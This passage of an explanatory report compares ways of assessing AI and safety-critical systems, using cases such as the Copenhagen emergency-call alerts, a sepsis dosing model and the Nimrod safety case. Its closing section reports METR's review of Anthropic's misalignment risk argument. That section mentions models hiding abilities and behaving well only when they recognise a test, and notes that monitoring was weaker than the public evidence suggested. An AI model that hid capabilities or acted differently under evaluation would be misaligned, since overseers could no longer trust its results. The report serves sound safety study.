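The 65 criteria narrow each question but still require the same kind of judgement. A company scores 25% if it has "partially addressed" a criterion and 50% if it has "moderately addressed" it. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that reasonable people might disagree about which applies. They reviewed the scores until few disagreements remained, and published over 100,000 words of quotations and reasons so that readers can challenge any score. But only one researcher made each initial score, so there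 was no second independent score to compare it with. A second, independent rater would have been especially useful for G42, which came third with 24%, because the assessors' own organisation, SaferAI, had helped to write G42's policy.

One statistical advantage of having many criteria is that a rater's errors partly cancel out in the total if the rater is too generous on some criteria and too harsh on others. The errors do not cancel if the rater is consistently harsh.

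Even with narrow criteria, two assessments can also disagree because they cover different things. Stelling and colleagues gave Meta 21% and Google DeepMind 20%, while another scorecard, AI Lab Watch, gave them 5% and 20%. Stelling and colleagues looked only at the companies' published safety policies, whereas other assessments also consider matters such as safety research.

### AI assessments that measured agreement

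For *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023), pairs of researchers independently judged, yes or no, whether ten developers met each of 100 indicators of openness. They agreed 85.2% of the time, with a kappa of 0.67. Agreement rose to 89.4% in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025). For *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (2025), volunteers rated how AI evaluation reports covered various social impacts. Where two people independently rated the same case, their ratings were identical 85.4% of the time and within one point of each other 96.2% of the time.

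*AIReg-Bench* (Marino, Hunter and colleagues, 2025), a test of legal judgement, is the closest AI counterpart to the broad nursing-home standards. It used a language model to write 120 extracts from the technical documents of fictional high-risk AI systems, including some for road traffic and emergency dispatch. Three people with legal training rated how likely each system was to comply with one article of the EU's AI Act, from 1 to 5. Their agreement was 0.65 on Krippendorff's alpha, a measure similar to kappa that can give partial credit when ratings are close. The three raters gave one credit-scoring system scores of 1, 5 and 5.

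Much of the disagreement came from two people, one consistently harsh and the other consistently lenient. Without them, alpha would have been 0.79. Training or discussion might have achieved a similar improvement without excluding anyone.

The 0.67 for narrow yes-or-no questions and the 0.65 for broad legal articles come from different statistics, scales and raters, so their similarity does not show that precision makes no difference. Many AI studies report no agreement figure. In *An Empirical Study and Assessment of EU AI Act Compliance Checkers*, Tao, Kahraman and colleagues (2026) found that online compliance checkers gave inconsistent and irreproducible results, but they did not calculate how often their own two annotators agreed, on the grounds that the task was small.

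### Language models as reviewers of safety cases

Safety cases should be a good test for structured frameworks because every reviewer can see the reasoning. In *LLMs as Judges*, Yu, Sivakumar and colleagues (2025) asked four language models to review four published assurance cases, a category that includes safety cases. Three were about safety, including one for a pump that lets patients control their own pain relief, and the fourth was about the security of a messaging server.

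The models rated each case from 1 (perfect) to 5 (totally flawed) on four criteria:

- whether a reader can follow how the evidence supports the claims
- whether the structure is free of errors, such as circular arguments
- whether the case is complete and unambiguous
- whether the argument survives criticism

The researchers tried three kinds of instructions and ran everything five times, which produced 960 reviews. The average ratings looked similar, between 2.5 and 3.75, but agreement on individual ratings was close to chance, with kappas from −0.16 to 0.15. Step-by-step instructions made the reviews much more informative but did not make the models agree.

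Some of the reviews were useful. DeepSeek-R1 found that the pump's safety case gave no evidence for its claim to have dealt with overdoses. Gemini 2.0 Flash found this too, but wrongly reported that a second claim with the same label also lacked support. All four models sometimes missed unfinished parts of an argument.

The low kappas may exaggerate how much the models disagreed. With only four cases and most ratings near 3, chance agreement is high and the cases show little real variation. Marino and colleagues deliberately varied how compliant their 120 extracts were. Their best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, came within one point of the median expert score on all but seven. All these models are also well behind today's. A more lasting problem is that Yu and colleagues did not have several human experts rate the same four cases, so we don't know whether people would have agreed more.

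### When assessors agree and are wrong

Two assessors can agree and both be wrong. Braithwaite and Braithwaite compare this to measuring with a 12-inch ruler that is really 13 inches long, which gives everyone the same wrong answer. Australian inspectors usually agreed on whether residents controlled their own money, which they checked by questioning staff, residents and visitors and looking at some documents. A full audit might have uncovered fraud that all of them had missed. American inspectors watched staff give out medicines and often found error rates of 10% or more that the Australian visits did not reveal. Two assessors who read only a manufacturer's summary of its scan reader could likewise agree on a wrong judgement.

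The Dutch meeting had a mixed effect on correctness, which the researchers measured by comparing each judgement with an official answer that experts had settled in advance. After the meeting, inspectors were better at telling riskier cases from less risky ones, but the standard they had agreed on was stricter than the inspectorate's. On professionalism, their average rating went from 0.26 points below the official answer to 0.85 above it, on a four-point scale.

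Detailed requirements do not guarantee correctness either. In Uganda, inspectors check public pharmacies against 67 measures, which officials had piloted thoroughly. *Inter-rater reliability and validity of good pharmacy practices measures* reports median agreement of 71% between inspectors and 69% with an expert's answer. When district inspectors decided whether to certify eight pharmacies, they matched the expert on only three. They approved four that the expert had rejected, and each of those four disagreements came from a single critical measure. An AI assessment with one decisive requirement, such as a working emergency stop, could go wrong in the same way even if the assessors agreed on nearly everything else.

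### A fair test of consistency

The trial described earlier, in which teams look for planted problems in one system, could measure consistency only if assessors judged many systems, some good and some bad. With one system, each assessor would give only one verdict.

Researchers could begin with written cases, which are cheap. In *Are inspectors' assessments reliable?*, Boyd, Addicott and colleagues (2016) sent English hospital inspectors ten short extracts from inspection reports and used their answers to simulate the ratings of whole teams. An AI version might use 40 descriptions of systems with planted faults, so that each had a correct answer. The researchers would randomly assign assessors to use a short list of principles or a structured framework, and have half of each group attend a consensus meeting first. Everyone would choose from the same three verdicts: approve, approve with conditions,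 or refuse. Otherwise the groups' kappas would not be comparable.

Forty cases would give only a rough estimate of agreement. If two assessors agreed on 80% of them and would have agreed on 50% by chance, kappa would be 0.6, with a margin of error of about 0.25. The researchers would therefore need several pairs of assessors in each group, or more cases.

Written cases also give every assessor the same facts. In the Australian study, about half of the disagreements arose because the two sides had collected different information, so a second stage should have assessors examine real systems and gather their own evidence. If the framework groups agreed more and were right more often, whether or not the groups first met to discuss sample cases, the framework would be worth the extra effort. If the advantage disappeared once the list groups had spent an hour discussing sample cases, a hospital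 could get the same consistency from a short list and a similar discussion.

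## Whether an assessment changes what is built or used

Even when assessors correctly agree that an AI system is dangerous, their assessment has a practical effect only if it leads someone to redesign the system, use it differently, refuse it or withdraw it. The idea of checking for effects is old. *Towards a framework for evaluating the safety, acceptability and efficacy of AI* (Morley, Morton et al., 2021) describes how medical researchers in the 1980s already wanted evaluations to cover a system's impact on care and patients as well as its correctness. But the largest group of the 41 papers it reviewed dealt with validation, which mainly compares a system's performance with existing benchmarks.

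### Reading a code of ethics

A direct way to test principles is to show them to some people but not others, then compare their decisions. *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?* (McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill, 2018) did this with the code of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a professional body. The participants, 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers, imagined starting work as lead developer at a fictional company. About half read that the company's culture rested on strong ethical standards. The rest read that it rested on the ACM code, saw a short version and could open the full text.

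Everyone then considered 11 situations, most adapted from dilemmas programmers had posted on an online forum. For each, they chose between two actions or said they were unsure.

The code made no statistically significant difference in any of the 11 situations, for students or professionals. In one situation, which resembled the Volkswagen emissions scandal, 21 of the 49 professionals who had seen the code were willing to write software that evades a test, as were 21 of the 56 who had not. The researchers repeated the analysis without the students who had barely looked at the code and still found no effect.

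The experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect. By a rough calculation, the two groups of professionals were only large enough to reliably reveal a difference of at least about 27 percentage points in a single situation. The comparison group had also read that ethics mattered to the company, so the experiment compared a detailed code with a vague appeal. Participants reported what they would do, which may differ from what they do at work. Studies in other fields have had mixed results, and several found that people made fewer unethical decisions when they had a code.

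The result suggests that quickly reading some principles does not change behaviour much. This is consistent with Mittelstadt's objection that principles need institutions to enforce them, but the study did not test enforcement or years of professional training.

McNamara and colleagues also tested whether knowing about a real scandal affects people's decisions. None of the 19 students who afterwards mentioned recognising the Volkswagen story had agreed to write the cheating software, compared with 12 of the other 44. A memorable scandal may guide people better than a general rule, although students who follow the news may also differ in other ways.

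### Principles in hospital research

In 2021 the World Health Organization published six principles for AI in healthcare. Ihaddouchen, Buijsman and colleagues (2025), in *Responsible artificial intelligence in healthcare*, reviewed 673 publications about hospital AI that touched on at least one of them. They counted a discussion as "in depth" if it included extended reasoning or examples, or if the principle had shaped the study's methods or results. If a publication only listed a principle, they counted that as a brief mention.

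| WHO principle | In depth, all 673 publications | In depth, the 44 that developed a system |
|---|---|---|
| Inclusiveness and equity | 49% | 36% |
| Transparency and explainability | 45% | 48% |
| Autonomy | 42% | 27% |
| Responsibility and accountability | 29% | 7% |
| Well-being and safety | 26% | 11% |
| Responsiveness and sustainability | 6% | 0% |

Overall, 83% of the publications discussed at least one principle in depth, but the review left out papers that mentioned none of the principles, and most of the papers it included were reviews or opinion pieces. The second column is more relevant to what developers build. Developers' papers often acknowledged the principles but rarely put them into practice. One exception was a system for predicting deaths in intensive care, which its developers designed to show which measurements mattered at each point in time.

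Only five of the 44 development papers discussed well-being and safety in depth. This count may be too low, because the reviewers searched for ethical keywords. They might have missed a team that measured its system's errors carefully without describing this as ethics.

The WHO's guidance does not seem to have led to deeper discussion. Publications covered an average of 2.0 principles in depth both before and after it appeared. This is weak evidence about the guidance, since the search ended in December 2023 and some of the later papers were probably under way when the WHO published it. None of the 44 systems had reached routine clinical use, so the review cannot show whether principles affect what hospitals adopt.

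### An ethical assessment of emergency calls in Copenhagen

A group of experts following a procedure should get more out of principles than someone who only reads them. *On Assessing Trustworthy AI in Healthcare* (Zicari, Brusseau and colleagues, 2021) describes such a group's assessment of a system that listens to emergency calls in Copenhagen and warns the dispatcher if the patient may be in cardiac arrest.

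After someone's heart stops, the chance of survival falls by about 10% for every minute without resuscitation. Copenhagen's dispatchers had been failing to recognise about a quarter of cardiac arrests during the call. A system made by the company Corti transcribes the call, looks for patterns in the questions and answers, and alerts the dispatcher on screen. On recordings from 2014, it typically recognised an arrest in 44 seconds, compared with 54 for the dispatchers. The World Economic Forum's *This AI detects cardiac arrests during emergency calls* (2018) reported that Corti was about to try the system in four more European cities. It went into routine use in Copenhagen in autumn 2020.

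The assessors used a process called Z-Inspection, which has the same seven requirements as ALTAI but adds a procedure. About 30 experts in medicine, law, ethics, computer science and other fields worked through scenarios of how people use the system, together with the researchers who had commissioned it. They first described problems in their own words. Four working groups then matched each problem to the requirements and agreed on a joint list.

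The experts found so many problems to discuss that they might never have finished. The list of requirements helped unexpectedly, because having to place each problem under a requirement made them converge.

They ended up with ten issues and nine conflicts between values. Among the problems were:

- Nobody had settled whether dispatchers must follow an alert or may ignore it, or who is liable if they ignore a correct one.
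- The system had learned only from Danish calls, and it missed more arrests when callers spoke another language or a strong dialect.
- Callers did not know that an AI system was listening.
- Neither the dispatchers nor the assessors could tell why a particular call triggered an alert.
- The system had no certification as a medical device, although it probably needed one.

Zicari and colleagues made five preliminary recommendations. The system's owners should explain its predictions to dispatchers, and either train it on more representative calls or warn dispatchers when a call is unlike the training data. They should also involve patients and callers, study how the dispatcher's questions affect the system's accuracy, and ask the authorities about certification.

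Most of these are specific enough to act on. But the assessors acknowledge that they cannot make an organisation follow their advice. They also had no access to the model, which belonged to the company, and the system was already in use. They conclude that independent experts should be able to assess such systems before deployment. GridOptions also reached its control room before anyone had completed a full risk assessment.

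### What the randomised trial found

The Copenhagen system is unusual because researchers also tested it in a randomised trial. *Effect of Machine Learning on Dispatcher Recognition of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest* (Blomberg, Christensen and colleagues, 2021) reports that the model processed 169,049 calls over 16 months. When it suspected a cardiac arrest, a computer decided at random whether the dispatcher would see the alert. The main analysis covered 654 calls in which the patient really was in cardiac arrest.

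| | Alert shown | Alert hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed cardiac arrests | 318 | 336 |
| Dispatcher recognised the arrest | 296 (93.1%) | 304 (90.5%) |
| Average time to recognition | 1.7 minutes | 1.7 minutes |
| Dispatcher began giving resuscitation instructions | 206 (64.8%) | 208 (61.9%) |

None of these differences was statistically significant, so the trial did not show that the alerts helped. Yet the model recognised 85.0% of the arrests across all the calls it processed, while dispatchers recognised 77.5%. Its accuracy was also almost the same as on the old recordings, so an assessor who looked only at the model would have found that it worked as promised.

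Fewer than one in five of the model's alerts was correct. Dispatchers in the two groups missed 54 cardiac arrests that the model had flagged, including 22 with the alert on the screen. If they had seen and followed every alert, they would have recognised all 54 but sent out 1,519 more ambulances, about 28 for each extra arrest recognised.

These figures help with one of the conflicts identified in the ethical assessment. Zicari and colleagues suggest that patients may die if dispatchers are allowed to ignore alerts, but that false alarms could take ambulances away from other patients. Survival after these arrests is generally below 10%, so recognising 54 more would save far fewer than 54 people. Whether this justifies 1,519 ambulance trips depends on how busy the service is and which other patients would have to wait.

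The trial left open whether the alerts help. By a rough calculation, its results fit anything from a loss of about two percentage points in recognition to a gain of about seven. Blomberg and colleagues had designed it to detect a ten-point improvement, but dispatchers without alerts already recognised 90.5% of the arrests in the trial, so even if dispatchers had followed every alert, recognition could have risen by only 9.5 points. The researchers also think they should have trained the dispatchers more. They measured recognition rather than survival, and told the assessors that measuring survival would have required several sites or about eight years.

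### What only one of them could show

The trial and the ethical assessment mostly dealt with different problems.

| Problem | Randomised trial | Ethical assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Alerts did not clearly improve recognition | Found | Taken from the trial |
| Obeying every alert would use many more ambulances | Measured | Raised in general terms |
| Dispatchers did not act on correct alerts | Measured | Suggested possible reasons |
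| The system works less well for some callers | Not reported | Raised |
| Callers do not know about the system | Not discussed | Raised |
| Liability for ignoring an alert is unclear | Not discussed | Raised |
| The system may legally be a medical device | Not discussed | Raised |

Only the trial could show that an accurate model had not made the dispatchers noticeably better. An expert might have predicted this, but could not have measured it by discussing scenarios. The last four problems in the table came only from the assessment. A larger trial of the same kind would not have revealed them, because it would still have compared average recognition rates.

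The assessment also offered possible explanations for the trial's result. The dispatchers may have distrusted alerts that nobody could explain, or grown tired of false alarms. They had also helped design the alert, and might have chosen one that was easy to ignore. The trial cannot show which explanation is right, and each calls for a different remedy.

However, the two studies were not independent. The assessors already knew the trial's results, and two of the trial's researchers, Stig Nikolaj Blomberg and Helle Collatz Christensen, also co-wrote the assessment. The assessors heard about the difficulty with some callers in a workshop with the trial team, so they may have been the first to write it down but not the first to notice it. There is also no way to tell whether they would have doubted the system's usefulness if they had seen only the impressive results on old recordings.

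Neither study had led to the system's withdrawal by July 2021, when the assessment came out. The system was already in routine use when the trial's results appeared that January. Keeping it may have been reasonable, since the trial found no sign that the alerts harmed patients and better training might have made them useful. But an emergency service can refuse a system more easily if it waits for the results before adopting it, because someone has to argue for removing a system that dispatchers already use every day.

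### Hazards that changed a sepsis system

A hazard-led assessment of the AI Clinician had a clear effect on the system. The AI Clinician is a research system that recommends doses of intravenous fluids and vasopressors, which raise blood pressure, for adults with sepsis in intensive care. *Artificial intelligence in health care* notes that experts still debate the right balance between the two treatments, and that more than 40% of patients with septic shock die in hospital.

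The system used reinforcement learning, a method in which software learns which actions lead to the highest reward. It was trained on past cases and initially received a reward if the patient was alive after 90 days and a penalty if the patient had died. This reward and penalty do not directly show which treatments are dangerous along the way.

*Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems* (Festor, Jia and colleagues, 2022) applied parts of the AMLAS safety framework to the AI Clinician, which recommends doses of intravenous fluids and vasopressors for sepsis. Expert clinicians helped the researchers define four hazardous choices: giving too much or too little of each treatment. The researchers then counted how often doctors had made these choices in 984,269 recorded treatment decisions.

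| Patient's condition | Hazardous choice | Decisions in this condition | Doctors chose it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very low blood pressure | No vasopressor and little or no fluid | 29,089 | 54% |
| High blood pressure | The maximum dose of vasopressor | 118,869 | 2.5% |
| Very low blood pressure and probably too little fluid in the body | No fluid | 661 | 54% |
| Normal or raised blood pressure and probably too much fluid in the body | The maximum dose of fluid | 9,409 | 37% |

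The original AI Clinician made fewer hazardous choices than the doctors on three of the four hazards. On the third, the difference was not statistically significant. The researchers then retrained the system with a reward that deducted 30 points for each hazardous choice, an amount they found by trial and error.

Doctors made a hazardous choice in 21,489 of the recorded decisions, or 2.2%. The original system did so in 20,079 (2.0%) and the retrained one in 18,929 (1.9%). The retrained system made 12% fewer hazardous choices than the doctors and about 6% fewer than the original. It recommended low doses of vasopressor more often, probably because the penalties trained it to treat low blood pressure that doctors had not treated.

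The findings led directly to a design change. Neither the code of ethics nor the Copenhagen assessment can be shown to have done this. One reason is that the hazards were precise enough for software to count and penalise. If the clinicians had asked only that the system "promote well-being", the developers would have had nothing to put into the reward. The assessment also came early, when changing the system meant retraining a model rather than disrupting a hospital. Some of the assessors had built the original system, which made it easy to act on the findings but made the assessment less independent.

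The improvement was modest. The retrained system still made nearly 19,000 hazardous choices, because the penalty made them less likely but did not rule them out. The evidence is also limited. Festor and colleagues counted these choices in the training data, whereas verification under AMLAS uses data that was not used to develop the model. No patient received treatment based on the system's advice, so nobody knows whether the change would prevent any harm.

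Some of the "hazardous" choices may also have been appropriate. Doctors were more likely to leave low blood pressure untreated in patients who were otherwise fairly well, and they may have judged that it would do no harm. If so, the penalty trained the system to give some patients a drug they did not need. A doctor may also deliberately keep blood pressure high after certain kinds of brain haemorrhage. Festor and colleagues acknowledge this problem and the lack of agreed thresholds for low or high blood pressure. Assessors who turn hazards into numbers make them easier for developers to act on, but should expect any mistakes in those numbers to affect what developers build.

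### Whether doctors stop unsafe advice

If a system still makes some hazardous recommendations, its safety depends on doctors noticing them. In *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, Festor, Nagendran and colleagues (2025) tested whether they do, using a simulated ward with a mannequin, a patient monitor, and a researcher playing the nurse. Each of 38 intensive-care doctors saw six patients with sepsis. The researchers invented the AI's recommendations, making four safe and two dangerous for each doctor. They then asked whether the doctor would stop the recommended treatment if a machine were about to give it automatically.

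Doctors stopped 83% of the unsafe recommendations, or 92% counting cases in which they asked for a senior opinion, which would probably have led someone to reject the advice. Nobody would have challenged the remaining six or so of the 76 unsafe recommendations. Doctors on real wards might stop fewer, because in the study the unsafe doses were extreme, the doctors had no time pressure, and they knew that nobody had tested the system on new patients.

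The doctors also stopped 29% of the safe recommendations. A hospital that relies on human oversight may therefore lose some of a good system's benefits, much as Copenhagen's dispatchers failed to act on correct alerts.

An assessor can use figures like these instead of assuming that a doctor will catch any mistake. Eye-tracking data from 19 of the doctors also raise doubts about the advice to explain the Copenhagen system's predictions. The doctors looked longer at unsafe recommendations than at safe ones, but paid no more attention to the explanations beside them. This is only indirect evidence, because dispatchers work faster and would see different explanations. But it is a reason to test an explanation on its intended users before counting it as a safeguard.

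### Late assessments and missing comparisons

In *A Critical Analysis of Trustworthy AI Tools, Mark Frameworks, and the Implementation*, Papademas, Ziouvelou and colleagues (2026) surveyed a catalogue of tools for trustworthy AI kept by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD). In July 2025 the catalogue contained 938 tools, including 24 trust marks, which are labels for systems or organisations that meet certain criteria. They found that the tools' most common stated aims were transparency, fairness and robustness, but they did not investigate whether any of the tools had changed a system.

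None of the studies described here compares what happened to assessed systems with what happened to similar systems that were not assessed. The Copenhagen trial randomised the alerts, so it measured the effect of the AI system, not of the ethical assessment. The 2025 simulation measured how doctors react to advice. The strongest evidence that an assessment changed anything still comes from the AI Clinician, a single research system that its developers did not intend for use on patients in that form.

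The trust marks also tend to come late. Papademas and colleagues found that they concentrate on testing and operation and cover design and data collection much less. At those stages an assessor can still recommend a warning, a restriction or a refusal, but changing what the system learned may mean collecting new data and retesting the system.

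## How each approach can give false reassurance

A favourable assessment of an unsafe system can do harm, because people who trust it may drop precautions or stop looking for problems. A list of principles lets an assessor reach a favourable conclusion with very little evidence, while a structured framework can produce so much documentation that few readers notice what is missing.

### How an unsafe system can pass a list

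Suppose a start-up assesses its AI scan reader against the words "safe, secure and robust". It can truthfully call the product safe because a doctor checks each result, secure because the software encrypts the scans, and robust because it did well in tests. The makers of a dangerous scan reader could give the same answers, so the answers don't help a hospital tell a safe product from a dangerous one. A claim that the product finds at least 90% of hip fractures in patients over 80 is more useful, because a trial could prove it wrong. Cotra (2026), who works at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, makes a similar point in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*. Cotra argues that AI companies' claims about the risk of losing control of their systems are too imprecise to verify or disprove.

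A list also leaves developers free to choose their evidence. Suppose the scan reader really finds 88% of fractures, and the start-up would like to report 90%. In a trial with 100 fractures, it has about one chance in three of finding 90 or more by luck. If it runs five such trials and reports only the best, its chance of reaching 90% in at least one of them is

1 − (1 − 0.334)⁵ ≈ 0.87

Every statement in the assessment would still be true. The developers may not intend to mislead, because it is easy to find faults in a trial that went badly and overlook the same faults in one that went well.

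Finally, most lists have no rule for when to stop a project or refuse approval. ALTAI has no pass mark. An assessor who finds good transparency but doubtful robustness has to decide whether the doubt is serious enough to block the product, and the easiest response is to record a concern and recommend monitoring. Managers will probably welcome that response if the company has spent two years on the product.

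An organisation can fix much of this without adopting a full framework. It can attach a measurable result to each principle, commit in advance to publishing every trial, and decide which findings would prevent deployment. These additions make the list of principles more work to apply and turn it into something like a framework.

### The Nimrod safety case

On 2 September 2006, Nimrod XV230, a Royal Air Force reconnaissance aircraft, caught fire in mid-air over Afghanistan. All 14 people on board died. The Nimrod had a safety case, and the UK government commissioned the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave to find out, among other things, why it had not prevented the accident. *The Nimrod Review* (Haddon-Cave, 2009) explains that the manufacturer, BAE Systems, and a Ministry of Defence project team had drawn up the case, with the defence company QinetiQ as independent adviser. The work took nearly four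 years and cost over £400,000, according to a passage of the review quoted in the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of deviance*.

The case was supposed to identify the aircraft's hazards, classify them and deal with the serious ones. But an extract in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230* records that BAE Systems had left 40% of the hazards "Open" and 30% "Unclassified". Hazard H73, a catastrophic fire around a hot-air duct, was both, so the two groups overlapped and between 40% and 70% of the hazards needed more work. At handover meetings in 2004, BAE Systems nevertheless gave the ministry and QinetiQ the impression that it had completed the task properly and they could sign it off.

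The framework had partly worked, since the analysts had a numbered entry for the critical fire hazard. An assessor asked only whether the system was "safe" might never have thought of the duct involved. But the entry didn't protect anyone, because nobody had properly assessed the hazard.

Human Factors 101's *A failure of leadership, culture and priorities* explains why the reviewers missed this. The ministry had contracted out the work and accepted the result with little challenge. According to the review, the ministry and QinetiQ "did not ask some intelligent questions". They could have asked how many hazards were still open. The people involved also assumed that the Nimrod was "safe anyway", because it had flown successfully for 30 years. In a passage quoted by Bruxelles2 (2009), Haddon-Cave says this assumption turned the safety case into a paperwork and "tickbox" exercise. Critics usually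 make that charge against lists, but a structured framework can also become a checklist if its users already believe they know the answer.

### What the review recommended

Haddon-Cave did not conclude that the military should give up safety cases. According to a passage of the review reproduced in Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review*, the team would have found the fire risks and prevented the loss of the aircraft if it had drawn up this safety case with proper skill, care and attention.

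One remedy was to replace safety cases with "Risk Cases". The new name may help in itself, because people who have to show that an aircraft is safe tend to look for support, while people who have to describe its risks look for trouble. Risktec's *The folly of ‘paper safety’* lists six principles that a Risk Case should meet, with the initials SHAPED:

- succinct
- home-grown
- accessible
- proportionate
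- easy to understand
- document-lite

"Home-grown" addresses the contracting out, since people who fly and maintain an aircraft are more likely to notice errors in a document about it. "Proportionate" resembles the last of the 4+1 software principles, which matches effort to risk. The other four terms would make the case easier for a busy officer to read and question.

Supporters of short lists could also claim most of these virtues. But a shorter document would not have been enough, because BAE Systems could have written a clear, succinct summary that left out hazard H73. The ministry needed a single page listing every open hazard, with the most severe at the top. Risktec adds that safety cases are worthless unless safety is also part of engineering and operations.

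### Where AI assurance might go wrong

*Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) identifies three dangers: assurance may address the wrong risks, use inadequate techniques for the right ones, or fail to communicate its claims to the public and others who rely on them.

Their evidence for the first danger comes from aviation, where they say no accident involving a modern aircraft has resulted from a failure to verify that the system met its safety requirements. Engineers know how to do this, though it is slow and expensive. The failures have come from requirements that did not deal with every hazard. In the two fatal Boeing 737 MAX crashes, for instance, the designers of MCAS, an automatic flight-control function, had not dealt with the hazard of a single faulty sensor. More testing against the same requirements would have increased reassurance without removing the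 hazard.

Bloomfield and Rushby think AI companies risk making the same mistake. The commitments companies made at the 2024 Seoul summit focus on malicious people using very powerful future systems. But a general-purpose model can also cause harm when an honest user of an ordinary product relies on something the model made up.

They found that company and national frameworks relied on weak techniques such as red-teaming, in which people attack a system to find its faults. When these tests revealed a problem, the usual remedy was to adjust the model, which they compare to a "fox guarding the henhouse". They prefer a separate guard that engineers can check more thoroughly. They are also cautious about Guaranteed Safe AI, a more rigorous proposal that would use a formal specification, a model of the world and a verifier to give mathematical guarantees. By their count, it covers only three of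 the eight steps in engineering a critical system. It leaves out hazard analysis, validation of the requirements and the overall assurance case, which they consider the most important and failure-prone steps. A proof built on an incomplete hazard analysis could be especially misleading because people trust proofs.

A correct safety claim could mislead people if its limits are left out. The SMIRK safety case covered only a simulated car on a rural road in daylight. If a sales brochure shortened this to "certified safe for pedestrians", it would reassure people about night driving in a city, which the engineers had never examined.

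Some of this criticism is now out of date. *International AI Safety Report Second Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) states that at least 12 companies had published frontier safety frameworks by November 2025. At least one company has since published a detailed argument about the risk from its models. However, the update describes the effectiveness of current safeguards as often uncertain.

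### Looking for reasons to doubt

One way to guard against false reassurance is to search an argument for defeaters, facts or events that would weaken or invalidate a claim. *A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases* (Gohar, Hunter and colleagues, 2025) sorts defeaters from six safety arguments, described in ten papers, into seven categories. Its examples from three of the categories concern small drones.

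| Category | Claim | Reason to doubt it |
|---|---|---|
| Logical fallacies | The drone is safe because its last 100 flights went well | Past success does not guarantee future safety |
| Context | The battery will be adequate for the mission | The pilot may miscalculate how long the mission takes |
| Validity of evidence | The wind is within the allowed limits | The model that predicts wind may have learned from data without tall buildings |

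The first row is the "safe anyway" assumption on a smaller scale. A hundred successful flights are some evidence of safety, but a drone that fails on 3% of its flights would have about a 5% chance of completing all 100.

In the team's example of a search for defeaters, the claim is that a drone's battery has enough charge to complete the flight. Suppose the flight will take eight minutes and the battery monitor shows 60%. The drone used 5% of its charge in each of two one-minute test flights, so eight minutes should take 40%, leaving a margin of 20 percentage points.

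A sceptic can raise at least two defeaters from the taxonomy. The monitor may be badly calibrated. If it reads 15 points too high, the real charge is 45%, which is still enough. The wind may also be stronger than it was during the test flights. If it raises consumption by a quarter, the flight takes 50% of a full charge, and 60% would cover that. An assessor who considered each doubt separately would therefore dismiss both. But if both happen, the drone needs 50% and has 45%, so it runs out after just over seven minutes.

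The operator can respond by checking the monitor against a second instrument, not flying in winds above a certain speed, or narrowing the claim to flights of up to six minutes. Each of these leaves a record that another engineer can check. People can ask the same questions about a list. For example, if the start-up says its scan reader is "robust because it performed well in tests", they can ask which tests it left out.

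Gohar and colleagues developed their taxonomy partly because people usually search for defeaters unsystematically, and the search can become superficial. Analysts may also have confirmation bias, the tendency to look for support for what they already believe. The taxonomy gives them places to look, but it is based on a small number of published cases and could miss new kinds of risk. An analyst who works for the developer may find a serious defeater and have a strong incentive to keep quiet about it.

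### METR's review of Anthropic's argument

The AI company Anthropic has let outsiders examine a structured safety argument along with evidence that the public cannot see. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, covers its general-purpose models, not a product for a hospital or an aircraft. One section deals with misalignment in high-stakes settings, where misalignment means that a model acts on aims its developers did not intend. The section has eight main claims, including these:

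- The models are unlikely to have strong abilities that they keep hidden.
- Severe misalignment that affects a model's behaviour everywhere, and that nobody has noticed, is very unlikely.
- Safeguards are likely to prevent a catastrophe from the kinds of misalignment that Anthropic knows about.
- Anthropic has considered enough of the ways in which a catastrophe could happen.

It also lists limitations, including that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes. If a model behaves well only when it recognises a test, its test results would overstate its safety.

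Anthropic concluded in its Risk Report that the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings was low. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed Anthropic's argument for METR in October, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because its models had limited capabilities, and less because of its safeguards and alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

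A reader who saw only that METR agreed that risk was low could easily take this as an endorsement of the argument. But if safety depends mainly on limited capabilities, the conclusion may not apply to a stronger model. The doubt about the methods matters even more. Suppose an assessor starts with a 10% suspicion that the risk is high, and the methods always give a favourable result when the risk is low. If they also give a favourable result 80% of the time when the risk is high, then after seeing one the assessor should still have a suspicion of

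(0.1 × 0.8) ÷ (0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 1) ≈ 8%

If the methods gave a favourable result in only 10% of high-risk cases, the estimated probability of high risk would fall to about 1%. The result would look the same in both scenarios, so a reader needs to know how often the methods miss a real danger.

The reviewers also saw Anthropic's internal version of the report, which included examples withheld from the public. These examples led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Nobody outside the company could have reached this conclusion from the published text, however carefully they checked its logic. Structured arguments can therefore also suffer from selective evidence. Anthropic may have had good reasons for withholding the examples, such as security, but the omission still made its monitoring look better.

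Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as relatively lightweight and based only on the internal report, so they could not check that report against other records. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed any part of the review. It removed nothing, and METR says it did not change any of its conclusions in response to Anthropic's comments.

Earlier in the year, METR had reached a similar verdict on a different section of Anthropic's February report, in which Anthropic argued that models automating research posed very little risk of catastrophe. METR (2026) agreed with the conclusion because of other evidence, including its own tests, but would probably have disagreed based on the report's evidence alone. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer in a staff survey as a "no". Readers who learn only that a company was right about its risk, and not that its argument was poor,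 may trust its next poor argument too.

### What a better framework could prevent

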